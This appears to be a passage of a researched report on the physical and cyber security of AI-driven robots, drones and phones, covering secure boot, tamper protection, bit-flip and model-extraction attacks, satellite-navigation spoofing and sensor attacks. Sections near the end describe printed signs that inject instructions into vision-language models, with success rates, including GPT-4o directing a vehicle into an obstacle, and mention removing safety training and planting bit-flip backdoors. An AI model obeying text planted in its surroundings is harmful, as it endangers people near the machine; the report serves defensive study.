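Old versions of the software have valid signatures too, so a thief could put back last year's version and exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. To prevent this, the chip can keep a counter that only goes up. Once the counter reaches 8, the start-up code rejects version 7. But then the operator can't go back either if version 8 turns out to be faulty. A careful manufacturer therefore raises the counter only after the new version has run well for a while, even though the old flaw stays exploitable until then.

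Engineers use debug ports, small connectors on the circuit board, to pause the processor and read its memory. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds an open port can copy the device's secrets, change the limits on its motors or bypass secure boot. The manufacturer can disable the ports permanently before selling the device, or lock them so that only someone with the right key can use them. Disabling them is safer but makes a broken robot harder to diagnose.

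Encryption protects stored data while the device is off. A phone typically makes the encryption key by combining the owner's passcode with a secret that never leaves the chip. Guesses therefore have to run on that chip, which can erase the key after ten wrong ones. With that limit, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit passcode. If the guesses could run on another computer at a thousand a second, it would try all million passcodes in under 17 minutes.

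Working alone makes a robot's or drone's secrets easier to steal, because there is usually nobody to type in a passcode. If a drone's computer restarts in flight, it must unlock its own storage within seconds or the drone will crash. A captor can therefore make the drone decrypt its data just by switching it on. Encryption still stops the captor from reading a memory chip they remove, but while the drone is running, its data is protected only by its other locks.

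### Isolation and attestation

Isolated execution limits what intruders can reach once they are in. A trusted execution environment, such as TrustZone on Arm processors, is an area of the processor with its own protected memory. It can hold the device's keys and use them on behalf of the main operating system without revealing them. Even an intruder with root access then can't copy the keys, although they may be able to use them while they control the device. But researchers have repeatedly found ways round such isolation, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 61 studies of attacks and defences.

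Attestation lets a device prove to a remote computer which software it has started. During start-up, each stage records the hash of the next. When a robot connects to its operator's server, the server sends it a random number. A protected part of the robot signs the hashes together with that number, and the server compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an altered robot from reusing an answer it recorded before the alteration.

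If the delivery robot had attestation but no secure boot, it would start with the altered speed limit, but the server would receive an unknown hash and could refuse to send the robot jobs. Attestation wouldn't stop a thief who never connects the robot to the server. It also wouldn't reveal an intruder who got in through a flaw after start-up, because the recorded hashes would still be the approved ones.

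For this to work, the server must know which device is answering. Some chips derive their identity from tiny manufacturing differences in their circuits, so they don't have to store a secret that a thief could find. Feng and colleagues note that a device with an authentic identity may still be running altered software. A root of trust also doesn't show that its own chip is free of malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. Buyers have to deal with that risk through inspection and their choice of supplier.

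### Seals, meshes and erased keys

Physical measures either show that someone has opened a device or respond while someone is opening it. A seal that tears when someone lifts the cover helps a hospital whose robot has come back from repair, as long as someone inspects the seal, but it doesn't help an army that never recovers its captured drone.

Devices designed to resist tampering contain sensors. A switch detects an open cover, and a mesh of very fine wires around the important chips detects drilling or cutting, because a broken wire changes the current. When a sensor detects tampering, the device usually erases its encryption keys. Erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time and makes gigabytes of encrypted data unreadable. The sensors need power even when the device is off, so it needs a battery, which adds weight.

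A false alarm can disable a device that no one has attacked. If a tamper sensor in the Army's tunnel robot had registered the robot's fall onto concrete as a break-in, the robot would not have started, although the fall had only bent a shaft.

The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the parts of a device that hold keys and use them to encrypt or sign. NIST, which publishes the standard, describes four levels of increasing security. The table gives the physical requirements as summarised in *FIPS 140 3 overview 1* (2019) by atsec, a company that tests such modules.

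| Level | Physical protection of the module |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover or enclosure, and visible evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and sensors on covers and doors that trigger a response; protection against abnormal conditions such as extreme voltage or temperature, or tests under such conditions |
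| 4 | Sensors and a response covering the whole enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

AMD's *Physical Security*, a chip maker's guide to these rules, says the response should erase all unprotected secrets immediately. From level 3 up, each seal needs its own number or other identification, according to atsec's *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024). Otherwise an intruder could break a seal and replace it with an identical one.

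A certificate covers only the module, so a robot with a level 3 chip can still have an open debug port on the board that drives its motors. A buyer should ask which part of the robot the certificate covers and whether the signature checks use that part. The date matters too, because NIST planned to move certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to a historical list after September 21, 2026.

### Side channels and induced faults

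An attacker can sometimes learn a chip's secrets without opening it. A chip's power use, timing and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and enough measurements of these side channels can reveal an encryption key. To make this harder, designers can make the chip take the same time whatever the key is, mix the key with random numbers, or limit how often the chip uses the key. FIPS 140-3 has a new section on such attacks, and modules at levels 3 and 4 must have their countermeasures tested.

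Side channels can also reveal a model's structure. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identified the structure of neural networks from how long each operation took on a phone's graphics processor. The attack was right in 97.2% of cases, even when the developers had disguised the operations' names. Knowing the structure makes a model easier to imitate, although it doesn't give the attacker the weights.

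In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip while it runs an important check. A brief change in voltage or in the clock signal can make the processor skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Feng and colleagues describe laser pulses that bypassed a small processor's permission checks by changing the values it read from memory. Most attempts fail, so a thief with more time is more likely to succeed. Designers respond with sensors for abnormal voltage, clock signals and light. They can also have the chip repeat each check and start only if every result agrees. If one disturbance in 10,000 defeats a single check and a second check fails independently, one attempt in 100 million defeats both. The gain is smaller in practice, because somebody who can time one disturbance well can probably time another.

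### What the Pentagon means by anti-tamper

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), known as Directive 5200.47E, defines anti-tamper as engineering work "to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, which is roughly the technology that gives a weapon its advantage. The purpose is to make it harder for an enemy to develop countermeasures, for technology to reach the wrong people, and for anyone to reverse-engineer a system and alter it. How much protection a system gets depends on how much damage its loss would do and how exposed it will be. People outside the weapon's programme must then evaluate the protection.

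Protecting a device's technology is different from keeping the device safe to use. Suppose a drone's enclosure sensor goes off in flight and the chip erases every key, including the one for the flight software. This protects the technology but makes the drone crash. A safer design would erase the target-recognition model and the radio keys but leave enough software to land. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, also requires anti-tamper mechanisms, but it addresses the risk of weapons doing something their commanders did not intend.

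### Copying the model

The AI model in a robot or phone may be the technology worth stealing. A copy saves a competitor the cost of training its own. It also lets an attacker look for the model's weaknesses in private.

Phone apps have protected their models badly. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with their own models left them unprotected. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which summarises that study, adds that 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. Together, these figures would mean that an attacker could obtain about four in five of the models. A later tool could extract models from apps and run 82.73% of them. Encryption alone is weak protection because the phone has to decrypt the weights whenever it uses them.

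Apple's own models are also fairly easy to read. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and system software and found readable weights in 368 of them. When they tested the models, inserting invisible characters into text messages changed the label that one advertising filter gave to 13 out of 20 messages. The stakes are low for an advertising filter, but the experiment shows that an attacker with a private copy of a model can test it at leisure for inputs that fool it.

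*THEMIS* (2025) aims to protect intellectual property by putting a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, into models that are already on people's devices. A watermark may help a company prove in court that a rival copied its model, but it won't stop an enemy from studying a captured drone.

Research on defences has concentrated on model theft. About half of the 44 defence studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed deal with intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the 17 attack studies. That emphasis suits app developers, who lose money when somebody copies a model, but a robot's operator usually has more to fear from an altered model.

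### Changing a few bytes

Agyemang and colleagues also altered a model on a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken (removed the built-in restrictions from). The model helps decide how to present suggestions, and its weights took up only 208 bytes. Overwriting 16 of them changed the model's answer from grouping events to showing the most recent on seven of eight test inputs, and produced a tie on the eighth. In the code they inspected, nothing checked the weights when the model loaded.

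The phone's main protection is a seal on the system files, which it verifies at start-up. On a phone that isn't jailbroken, this seal prevents the change even if an intruder has root access. Restarting the test device restored the original weights. Agyemang and colleagues changed only the model's own answers and did not show that this made a phone feature misbehave. The finding is therefore not very alarming for ordinary iPhone owners, but it is more worrying for robots without a secure start-up, where a similar edit could survive every restart.

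Checking the weights before each use would close this gap, but some models are supposed to change. Apple lets developers build models that continue learning on the phone, and 11 of the files in the study, including the altered model, had this option switched on. A check against a fixed signature would fail after legitimate learning as well as after tampering. The device would need to sign each new version itself, with a key that only the learning program can use. An attacker who took over that program could still get a bad model signed.

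An attacker may not have to write to the file. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges, and reading one row of cells very rapidly can make charge leak from nearby rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to do this in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attacker runs a program on the card at the same time as the victim, without holding the card.

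The tested models stored each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten for its digits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by 65,536, to 32,768. Flipping one of the digit bits used in other trials would raise it to 0.53 at most, and those flips did almost no harm. One flip in the top exponent bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, which recognises images, from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. That was the worst of 50 attempts on different weights, but on average across five models, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy.

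The storage format therefore affects how fragile a model is. Many models for small devices use 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. In the format that *ROBBIN* (2026) describes, each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 multiplied by a fixed scale, so flipping one bit changes the weight by at most about half its range. This rules out the most extreme errors, but *ROBBIN* is about using bit flips to plant a backdoor, or hidden trigger, which doesn't depend on one enormous weight. The bits that can flip differ from chip to chip, so an attack developed on one robot may not work on another.

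Error-correcting memory stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit. Lin and colleagues found that on the A6000 it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Although this overhead is modest, *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud services had error correction switched off by default on the cards they rent out.

By 2026, the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence was no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA workstation card with error correction off, up to 23,500 times as many as in 2025. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same small block of memory. The usual correction method can detect two flips in a block but can't repair them, and it may miss three. On an A6000 with error correction on,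 the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each made the card unusable until somebody reset it. The researchers also used such errors to gain wider control of the system.

Neither experiment used a robot, and a robot's computer seldom runs a stranger's program unless the stranger has already broken in. Earlier researchers used Rowhammer on phones, though, so the problem isn't limited to workstation cards. Rechecking the weights at intervals would catch a bit flip that happens after the start-up check. If the altered model issued an erratic command, a runtime monitor on separate hardware could still stop the arm.

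### Retraining a stolen model

A thief with a copy of the weights can also train the model further. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals depend on the same weights as its other skills, and a fairly small amount of further training can remove them. If the original robot checks its weights, secure boot can keep the retrained model off that robot, but the thief can still run it on a different machine.

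Some researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant weights, meaning models whose safeguards survive retraining. They have worked mostly on language models, with discouraging results. Safeguards that withstood their developers' retraining tests have failed when other researchers changed the training settings or data. Testers can cover only the methods they think of, while a thief can keep trying new ones on a private copy of the model. Until safeguards reliably survive retraining, robot makers should keep their most important limits outside the model, in the monitors and motor drives, and assume that safety training will not survive a leak.

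### Owners who want to get in

These locks shut out anyone without the right key, including the owner. A laboratory that wants to run its own controller on its robot fails the same signature check as a thief would. Sometimes locking out the owner is deliberate. Directive 5200.47E also applies to sales to foreign governments, so an army that has bought an American drone may be both its operator and one of the parties that the anti-tamper measures are meant to keep out.

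As a compromise, some Android phones let the owner unlock the start-up process and install other software, but first erase the data stored on the phone. A thief who does this gets a working phone but none of the owner's messages. Erasing data does much less to make a robot safe, because the main danger is what the robot does afterwards. Someone who wipes a humanoid and installs their own controller can still make it hit people.

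It would be better to lock the parts of a robot separately. Owners could replace the VLA and the planner as they like, while a separate chip with its own key enforces limits on speed and force. The laboratory could then experiment without removing the protection for people around the robot. A factory that keeps its robot behind a fence might have a good reason to raise those limits, and could ask the manufacturer or a qualified engineer to do it.

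Locks also shut out people who check the manufacturer's work. Agyemang and colleagues needed a jailbroken device for their test, and Laflamme had to break into a Go2 to show its flaws. If manufacturers could shut these people out completely, owners would hear about fewer flaws, but attackers with a well-equipped laboratory would still find some.

Repairs raise the same problem. A robot that accepts only cameras and joints with the manufacturer's digital signature is harder to sabotage with a doctored part, but this restriction also lets the manufacturer charge whatever it likes for spares. If the company closes, nobody can sign new parts or security fixes, so the robot will reject them and any flaws in the last version will remain. The Pentagon can demand its own keys, and the White House order of June 2026 against interference by suppliers gives it a reason to. A hospital with six robots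 has less influence, but before buying them it can ask who will get the keys if the manufacturer stops supporting the model.

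## How can a device be misled without being altered?

Secure boot, seals and encryption protect what is inside a device, but an outsider can mislead the device without altering its contents. Every sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the timing of a radio signal or the brightness of a scene. If an outsider supplies that quantity, the sensor measures it correctly but gives the software false information about the world. The operator's own software, unaltered and still passing every signature check, can then steer the robot into a wall.

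### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

A satellite receiver works out its position from timing. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal, and radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the arrival time gives a distance:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × error of the receiver's clock

The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. If one signal arrives a third of a microsecond late, the receiver places that satellite 100 metres too far away. Someone who controls the timing of all the signals can therefore make the receiver calculate any position they like.

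Satellite navigation signals are easy to overpower because they reach the ground weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise. Jamming leaves the device without a position, which it can detect, whereas spoofing gives it a wrong position that looks normal. The survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes a portable spoofer made from cheap radio equipment and public software.

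*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews how false satellite navigation signals affect phones. At a navigation conference in Portland in 2017, an improperly terminated signal simulator caused phones within about 10 metres to show the wrong date or time. In a deliberate experiment, researchers fed false positions to a phone giving a driver directions, and the driver ended up as much as a kilometre from the destination without noticing.

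Phones don't always accept forged satellite signals. One team sent three Android phones signals for a false position 144 kilometres away. The phones picked up the signals but often didn't use them to calculate their location, perhaps because they could still use mobile networks, Wi-Fi and a second satellite frequency. The team then tested 18 devices, moved the false position to 12 kilometres away and jammed the real signals beforehand. Many more phones reported the false position. Because the team changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which mattered most.

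Android has no built-in defence against spoofing, according to Argo and colleagues, although it has let apps read raw satellite measurements since version 7. Apps can use these in several ways:

- A receiver reduces its amplification when more radio power arrives. If the amplification drops and the satellite signals get less clear, somebody is probably jamming. If it drops and some signals get clearer, somebody is probably spoofing. Unfortunately, phone makers report amplification differently, and on some phones the number rises when it falls on others.
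- Real satellites are spread across the sky, so a passing lorry blocks some signals and leaves others alone. Forged signals from a single antenna share one path and tend to get stronger and weaker together. This comparison works across different phones, but a spoofer with several antennas would be harder to catch.
- A phone's accelerometer and gyroscope measure its movement without radio signals. One group compared them with the satellite position and detected strong spoofing on all three phones it tested. The warning value also rose where signals were weak or bounced off surroundings, so the group had trouble keeping false alarms low. It also ran the calculations on a separate computer.

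A false location can compromise a phone's security or enable fraud. Google has offered a feature that relaxes a phone's lock in places its owner trusts, so a thief who could spoof the owner's home location might unlock the phone without the passcode. A rideshare driver could also spoof their own phone's location to make a trip look longer and overcharge the passenger. A warning on the screen would not prevent this, because the phone's owner is the attacker.

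### Signed satellite messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered a more direct defence since July 24, 2025. Its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that navigation data really came from Galileo. The usual check takes three consecutive blocks of 30 seconds:

1. A satellite sends its navigation data.
2. It sends a tag, a short code calculated from that data and a secret key.
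3. It publishes the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and accepts the data if the two match.

Once the key is public, anyone can calculate valid tags with it. The receiver therefore rejects messages whose time differs too much from its own clock, typically by more than 30 seconds. Each key is the hash of the one Galileo will publish next, so the receiver can check that a new key is genuine by hashing it back to one it already trusts, but nobody can calculate an unpublished key from the published ones.

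Galileo's message authentication, OSNMA, depends on the receiver's clock. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, tested two commercial receivers and two open-source programs. A Septentrio receiver rejected old recordings of real signals as long as its clock was right, but it got the time from a public server and could not verify where the replies came from. After the researchers set its clock back, it accepted a recording 150 seconds old. A u-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old. The researchers also forged new messages with keys that Galileo had already published, and the u-blox receiver reported an authenticated position in the middle of the Atlantic.

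With the laboratory's equipment at its strongest setting, the forgery worked in every trial up to 4 metres, gave mixed results at 5 and 6 metres, and failed from 7 metres on. Wang and colleagues note that better antennas would extend the range. They did not break the cryptography. They recommend protecting the clock with authenticated network time and a rule against large backward jumps, and suggest giving each region a different key so that a published key would not work everywhere.

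The signature also covers only the message's contents, not its time of arrival, which a receiver uses to measure distance. Galileo's operators plan a separate service to authenticate the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that OSNMA neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming, though it reduces the harm from spoofing. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified systems complement it.

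New trucks and buses registered in the EU have had to carry a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025, and one company has built OSNMA into a chip for wearables and asset trackers. But according to Argo and colleagues, ordinary phones can't yet use full message authentication across several satellite systems.

### False echoes, sounds and touches

LiDAR, like satellite navigation, depends on timing. A laser pulse takes 200 nanoseconds to reach a wall 30 metres away and come back. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor registers an object 15 metres away. False pulses that are stronger or more frequent can also hide a real object among false readings, which is more dangerous if that object is a person.

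In 2025, researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University did this to a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour, using equipment that tracked the car from up to 110 metres away. Some newer LiDARs give their pulses a pattern so that they can reject pulses from other sources. The researchers also got past this protection, although they needed to know the timing of the sensor's scan. A robot that also has radar or a camera may still detect the object.

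Drones and walking robots balance with gyroscopes. A small gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass whose movement changes when the device turns. A loud sound at the right pitch can shake the same mass. In 2015, researchers at the South Korean university KAIST found that seven of 15 gyroscope models reacted this way, and they made a drone crash with a speaker close to its sensor. Engineers can choose a gyroscope that resonates at a pitch less convenient for an attacker or surround it with foam, but the foam must not stop it from measuring the drone's real movement.

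Sound too high for people to hear, above about 20 kilohertz, can carry commands to a voice assistant. Microphones pick up such sound and distort it slightly. If tones of 25 and 26 kilohertz arrive together, the distortion adds a tone at the difference, 1 kilohertz, which is within the range of speech. In 2017, a team at Zhejiang University in China used this effect from less than two metres away to give phones and other devices commands that people nearby couldn't hear. Better filtering in the microphone reduces the effect. Phone makers can also limit what a voice command can do while the phone is locked, which protects against commands spoken aloud as well.

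Electromagnetic interference affects the circuits that carry a measurement, because any wire can act as an antenna. In 2022, another team that included Zhejiang researchers produced false touches on phone screens without touching them. The equipment had to be within about 4 centimetres of the screen, so the likely victim is somebody who puts a phone face down on a café table. Metal shielding helps, but a touchscreen can't sit behind a metal plate, and on a drone the metal adds weight.

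### Printed patterns in front of a camera

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker designs, usually by computer, to make a neural network misclassify an image. It looks like a colourful sticker, but it may cause the network to fail to detect a person wearing it or to misclassify a road sign it is stuck to.

VLAs have the same weakness. Taowen Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that one small patch in the camera's view could reduce a robot's success rate to zero on some simulated tasks. They designed the patch with full access to the model, which an attacker could get from a leaked copy or a captured robot. Ordinary changes of scene sometimes make a VLA fail by chance, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case.

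*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) lists 29 methods of attacking robots' vision. Fifteen change the image inside the computer, which an outsider without access to the device can't do. The other 14 change the scene, but the survey lists real-world test data for only four of them. Most of the rest used existing image collections or simulators. Printing, glare and an awkward viewing angle can weaken a pattern that works on a screen.

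Operators can't fix a manipulated environment with ordinary security measures. Ma and colleagues warn that the manipulation can keep working across different models and even after software updates, because nothing in the software was broken. Training a model on many adversarial patches helps it resist similar ones. A runtime monitor that gets distances from a separate sensor can still stop a robot arm from hitting somebody, whatever the camera shows.

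### Signs that a machine takes as orders

Robots that understand language may obey text they read in their surroundings, a weakness older machines didn't have. An attacker can exploit this with writing on a piece of paper, without needing a laser or radio.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on systems in which a vision-language model turns camera images into written decisions about what a vehicle should do. In two simulated tasks, a drone chose a roof for an emergency landing and searched for a particular police car. A third system chose a car's next action from street images. The researchers assumed that the attacker could place a sign in view, test signs on the model beforehand and know the model's standing instructions. They used GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL.

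They also tested a small robotic vehicle with a second one parked in front of it as an obstacle, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed signs and put them on the obstacle or beside it. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted in scenes that were not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, without and with sign | InternVL, without and with sign |
|---|---|---|
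| Choosing a landing roof | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Choosing a car's action | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside it | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

GPT-4o was much more reliable than InternVL when no sign was present, but signs misled it much more easily, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. InternVL's figures look less alarming partly because it already made many of the same mistakes without a sign. In the driving task, the sign raised its rate of these mistakes by only 18 percentage points.

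On the real vehicle, GPT-4o detected the obstacle and reported the risk of a collision, but still directed the vehicle to go ahead because of the sign. The rates come from photographs taken in different positions and light, so they measure wrong decisions, not crashes. A simulated drone flew the whole manoeuvre. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the cluttered roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

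A hastily written sign is less likely to work. On the landing task, plain black-and-white signs succeeded 25.5% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% when the researchers also optimised their appearance. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English worked too, so passers-by might not understand a sign that the robot follows.

### The same trick on smart glasses

Someone wearing smart glasses can ask what is in front of them, and a blind person may rely on the answer to cross a room. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues placed printed texts in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models, so the results don't show how the glasses' own assistant would have answered.

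Increasing the distance reduced the attacks' success more than dim light or an oblique view did. For the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, the attacks succeeded in 67% of cases at 1 metre and 29% at 2.5 metres. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 26% to zero over the same distances. The team also tried foreign languages and fluorescent ink visible only under ultraviolet light, but gave no separate success rates for them.

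In the most serious task, the model had to judge whether the way ahead was safe when there were stairs. In bright light and within 2 metres, the text misled Qwen3-VL-235B every time, Claude Sonnet 4 in 62% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash never. Operators have to test a model again after updating it, because a newer version can be easier to mislead on some tasks. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 88% to zero on the stairs task but rose from 23% to 54% on a task about finding the exit.

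### Separating instructions from observations

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the lack of strict isolation between a model's standing rules and the input it receives from users or the environment. A traditional program keeps commands and data apart, but a language model receives both in one stream and has to infer from context which parts to follow as instructions.

One defence is to remove suspicious text before the model sees it. The filter proposed by Li and colleagues finds text in the image, uses a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs anything that scores above 0.7 out of 1. On the stairs task, the filter cut the attack's average success rate across the 12 models from 49% to 8%, though the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was still 23%. Li and colleagues call the filter a prototype and do not report how often it blurs useful signs.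 They point out that future attacks may look more like natural parts of the scene.

Ignoring all text would make a robot harder to mislead with signs but worse at nearly everything else. A delivery robot, for example, needs to read door numbers and wet-floor notices. Burbano and colleagues also reject the idea of obeying only authenticated people in public places, because a self-driving car has to follow a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. A household robot could use authentication much more easily because only a few people are entitled to direct it.

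Even perfectly separating observations from orders would solve only part of the problem. A robot that never treats a sign as an order can still be misled by a false claim on the sign, for example that a damaged roof is safe, and this can be as harmful as following an order. The robot has to compare the claim with other evidence. In the experiment with the two vehicles, an ordinary distance sensor connected to a separate brake could have prevented the collision without interpreting any text.

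### What a plausibility check can catch

The simplest way to detect a false reading is to check whether it is physically possible. If a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and its position from satellite navigation jumps 12 kilometres in one second, that position is wrong. This check needs almost no computing power and no knowledge of the attack.

A patient attacker can stay within the limit by moving the false position away from the true one gradually. At 0.5 metres per second, no single step looks impossible, but after ten minutes the robot is 300 metres off course. Motion sensors can reveal such a drift only while their own errors are small. If a cheap accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the error in position is half of that times the square of the time, or 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. After ten minutes it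 is 9 kilometres, which is too large for the accelerometer to reveal a 300-metre deviation. A wheeled robot can track its position more accurately by counting wheel turns, but a drone doesn't have that option.

Some developers want to check a robot's actions with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes a particular action. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of a "predictive safety illusion," in which a confident but wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look approved. If a false LiDAR reading has already removed a person from the model's representation of the room, the model may correctly predict that the arm's path is clear in that representation, even if the person is standing in it.

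### Why three sensors may be no better than one

Many designs use three sensors and take the middle value. Suppose a robot is 100 metres along a street. Two sensors report 100 and 101 metres, and an outsider makes the third report 140. The middle value is 101, so the attack fails. If the outsider can make two of them report 140, the middle value is 140, even though the remaining sensor is still accurate.

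Now suppose an attack on any one sensor succeeds 5% of the time. If the three attacks are independent, the chance that at least two succeed is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Suppose a device has three sensors and follows the majority. If each sensor has an independent 5% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least two are deceived is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the chance with one sensor. But if all three are satellite receivers on the same roof, one transmitter can deceive them together, and the chance is still 5%. Replacing one receiver with a wheel counter doesn't help, because the two remaining receivers can outvote it. The operator needs three sensors that depend on different physical quantities, such as radio signals, wheel turns and camera images.

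The robot could instead stop whenever the sensors disagree. An outsider would then have to deceive all three in the same way to misdirect it, which would happen about once in 8,000 attempts if the attacks are independent. But deceiving any one sensor would now be enough to stop the robot, and attacks on all three would achieve this 14% of the time. A hospital may accept that risk for a robot in a quiet corridor, but stopping isn't an option for a drone in the air.

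Sensors may also share a weakness that isn't obvious from a parts list. A camera that finds its position by matching buildings to a map may use the satellite position to decide which part of the map to load. In the Galileo experiment, the receiver compared satellite time with its own clock, which looked like an independent check, but Wang and colleagues manipulated both. The two false times agreed to within 0.061 seconds in the Septentrio test, so their agreement was not evidence that either was correct.

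### How much of this works outside the laboratory?

The strongest evidence for satellite navigation comes from the field. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, especially around the Baltic, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. Argo and colleagues cite an event in Haifa, Israel, where several phones reported false positions. Drones in Ukraine also routinely face jamming. Operators working outdoors in such regions should assume that satellite positions will sometimes be missing or wrong.

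The other channels lack comparable field evidence. The LiDAR experiment on a moving car comes closest to real conditions, but it took specialised tracking equipment and skilled people. Sound, ultrasound and electromagnetic pulses worked at short distances, mostly on particular sensor models. Someone who wants to stop one delivery robot can push it over with much less effort, so these methods are more worrying when an attacker wants to remain unnoticed or can't reach the machine.

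The distance at which an attack works in a laboratory may understate or overstate its range elsewhere. It may understate the range because researchers often use weak transmitters in controlled surroundings to avoid disturbing real users, and a criminal or an army would not accept those limits. It may overstate the range because researchers can choose a cooperative target, repeat a trial and adjust their equipment between attempts.

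Written signs deserve more attention than their short record suggests, because they cost little and keep working after the attacker has left. If a sign misleads only 2% of the robots that pass it, and 100 pass each day, it misleads about two a day until somebody takes it down. The published tests used general-purpose models, indoor scenes and a small vehicle, so nobody knows whether 2% is realistic for a commercial robot. A manufacturer could find out with some paper and a few days of testing, and a buyer can reasonably ask for the result.

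## What should a device do when its connection fails?

A device can lose its connection because someone jams the signal, a hill or lift blocks it, or a company closes its servers. The device usually cannot tell which has happened, because in each case messages stop arriving. The amount of harm depends on which decisions the device can make without the connection and on its fallback behaviour, meaning what it does when it can no longer carry out its task safely.

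### Where the decisions happen

In a remote design, the device sends its sensor data to a distant computer, which runs the AI model and sends back an answer. If the connection fails, the device can do almost nothing, so an outsider can effectively switch it off by cutting the link. An outsider who takes over the distant computer can direct every device that relies on it. Someone who steals the device gains less, because the model isn't stored on it.

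Remote decisions also take longer. The delivery robot from the earlier examples travels at 2 metres per second and needs 1.5 metres to stop. If it had to wait an extra second for a remote computer to recognise a pedestrian, it would need 3.5 metres. This is a good reason to control braking and balance on the robot itself, even if other tasks run remotely.

If the model runs on the device, losing the connection cuts off new instructions, supervision and updates, but the device can continue its task. An outsider gains little by cutting the connection, unless they want to stop the operator from intervening. An outsider who takes over the connection can still send a false destination or an altered update if the device doesn't check who sent it.

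Many devices make quick decisions themselves and send slow or difficult ones to a larger model or a person. The effect of a lost link depends on which decisions the designers assigned to the device. A robot that walks by itself but gets its routes from a server can still balance without the link, but it can't get new routes. An outsider who cuts the link leaves such a device without help on the cases it handles worst, and one who takes control of the link can send it false answers, for example by confirming that a blocked road is clear.

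### A wearable without its servers

The Humane AI Pin, a chest-worn assistant with a small projector, was close to a purely remote design. It shipped in April 2024 (Fortune, 2025), and customers had reportedly bought about 10,000 by that August (Wareable, 2025). HP then acquired Humane for $116 million, but HP's plans did not include the pin.

In a letter dated February 18, 2025, Humane told customers that their pins would stop working on February 28 (The Decoder, 2025). Calls, messages, AI answers and cloud storage all ended that day. Humane said the pin would still have "offline features like battery level" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Owners had until the deadline to download their photos and notes before Humane deleted them. Only those still inside the 90-day return window could get a refund.

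Nobody had attacked the pins, and their hardware still worked. But an intruder who shut down the same servers would have had the same effect on every owner at once. A buyer can check for this dependence before paying by switching off a device's network connection and seeing what it still does.

### Waymo in San Francisco's power cut

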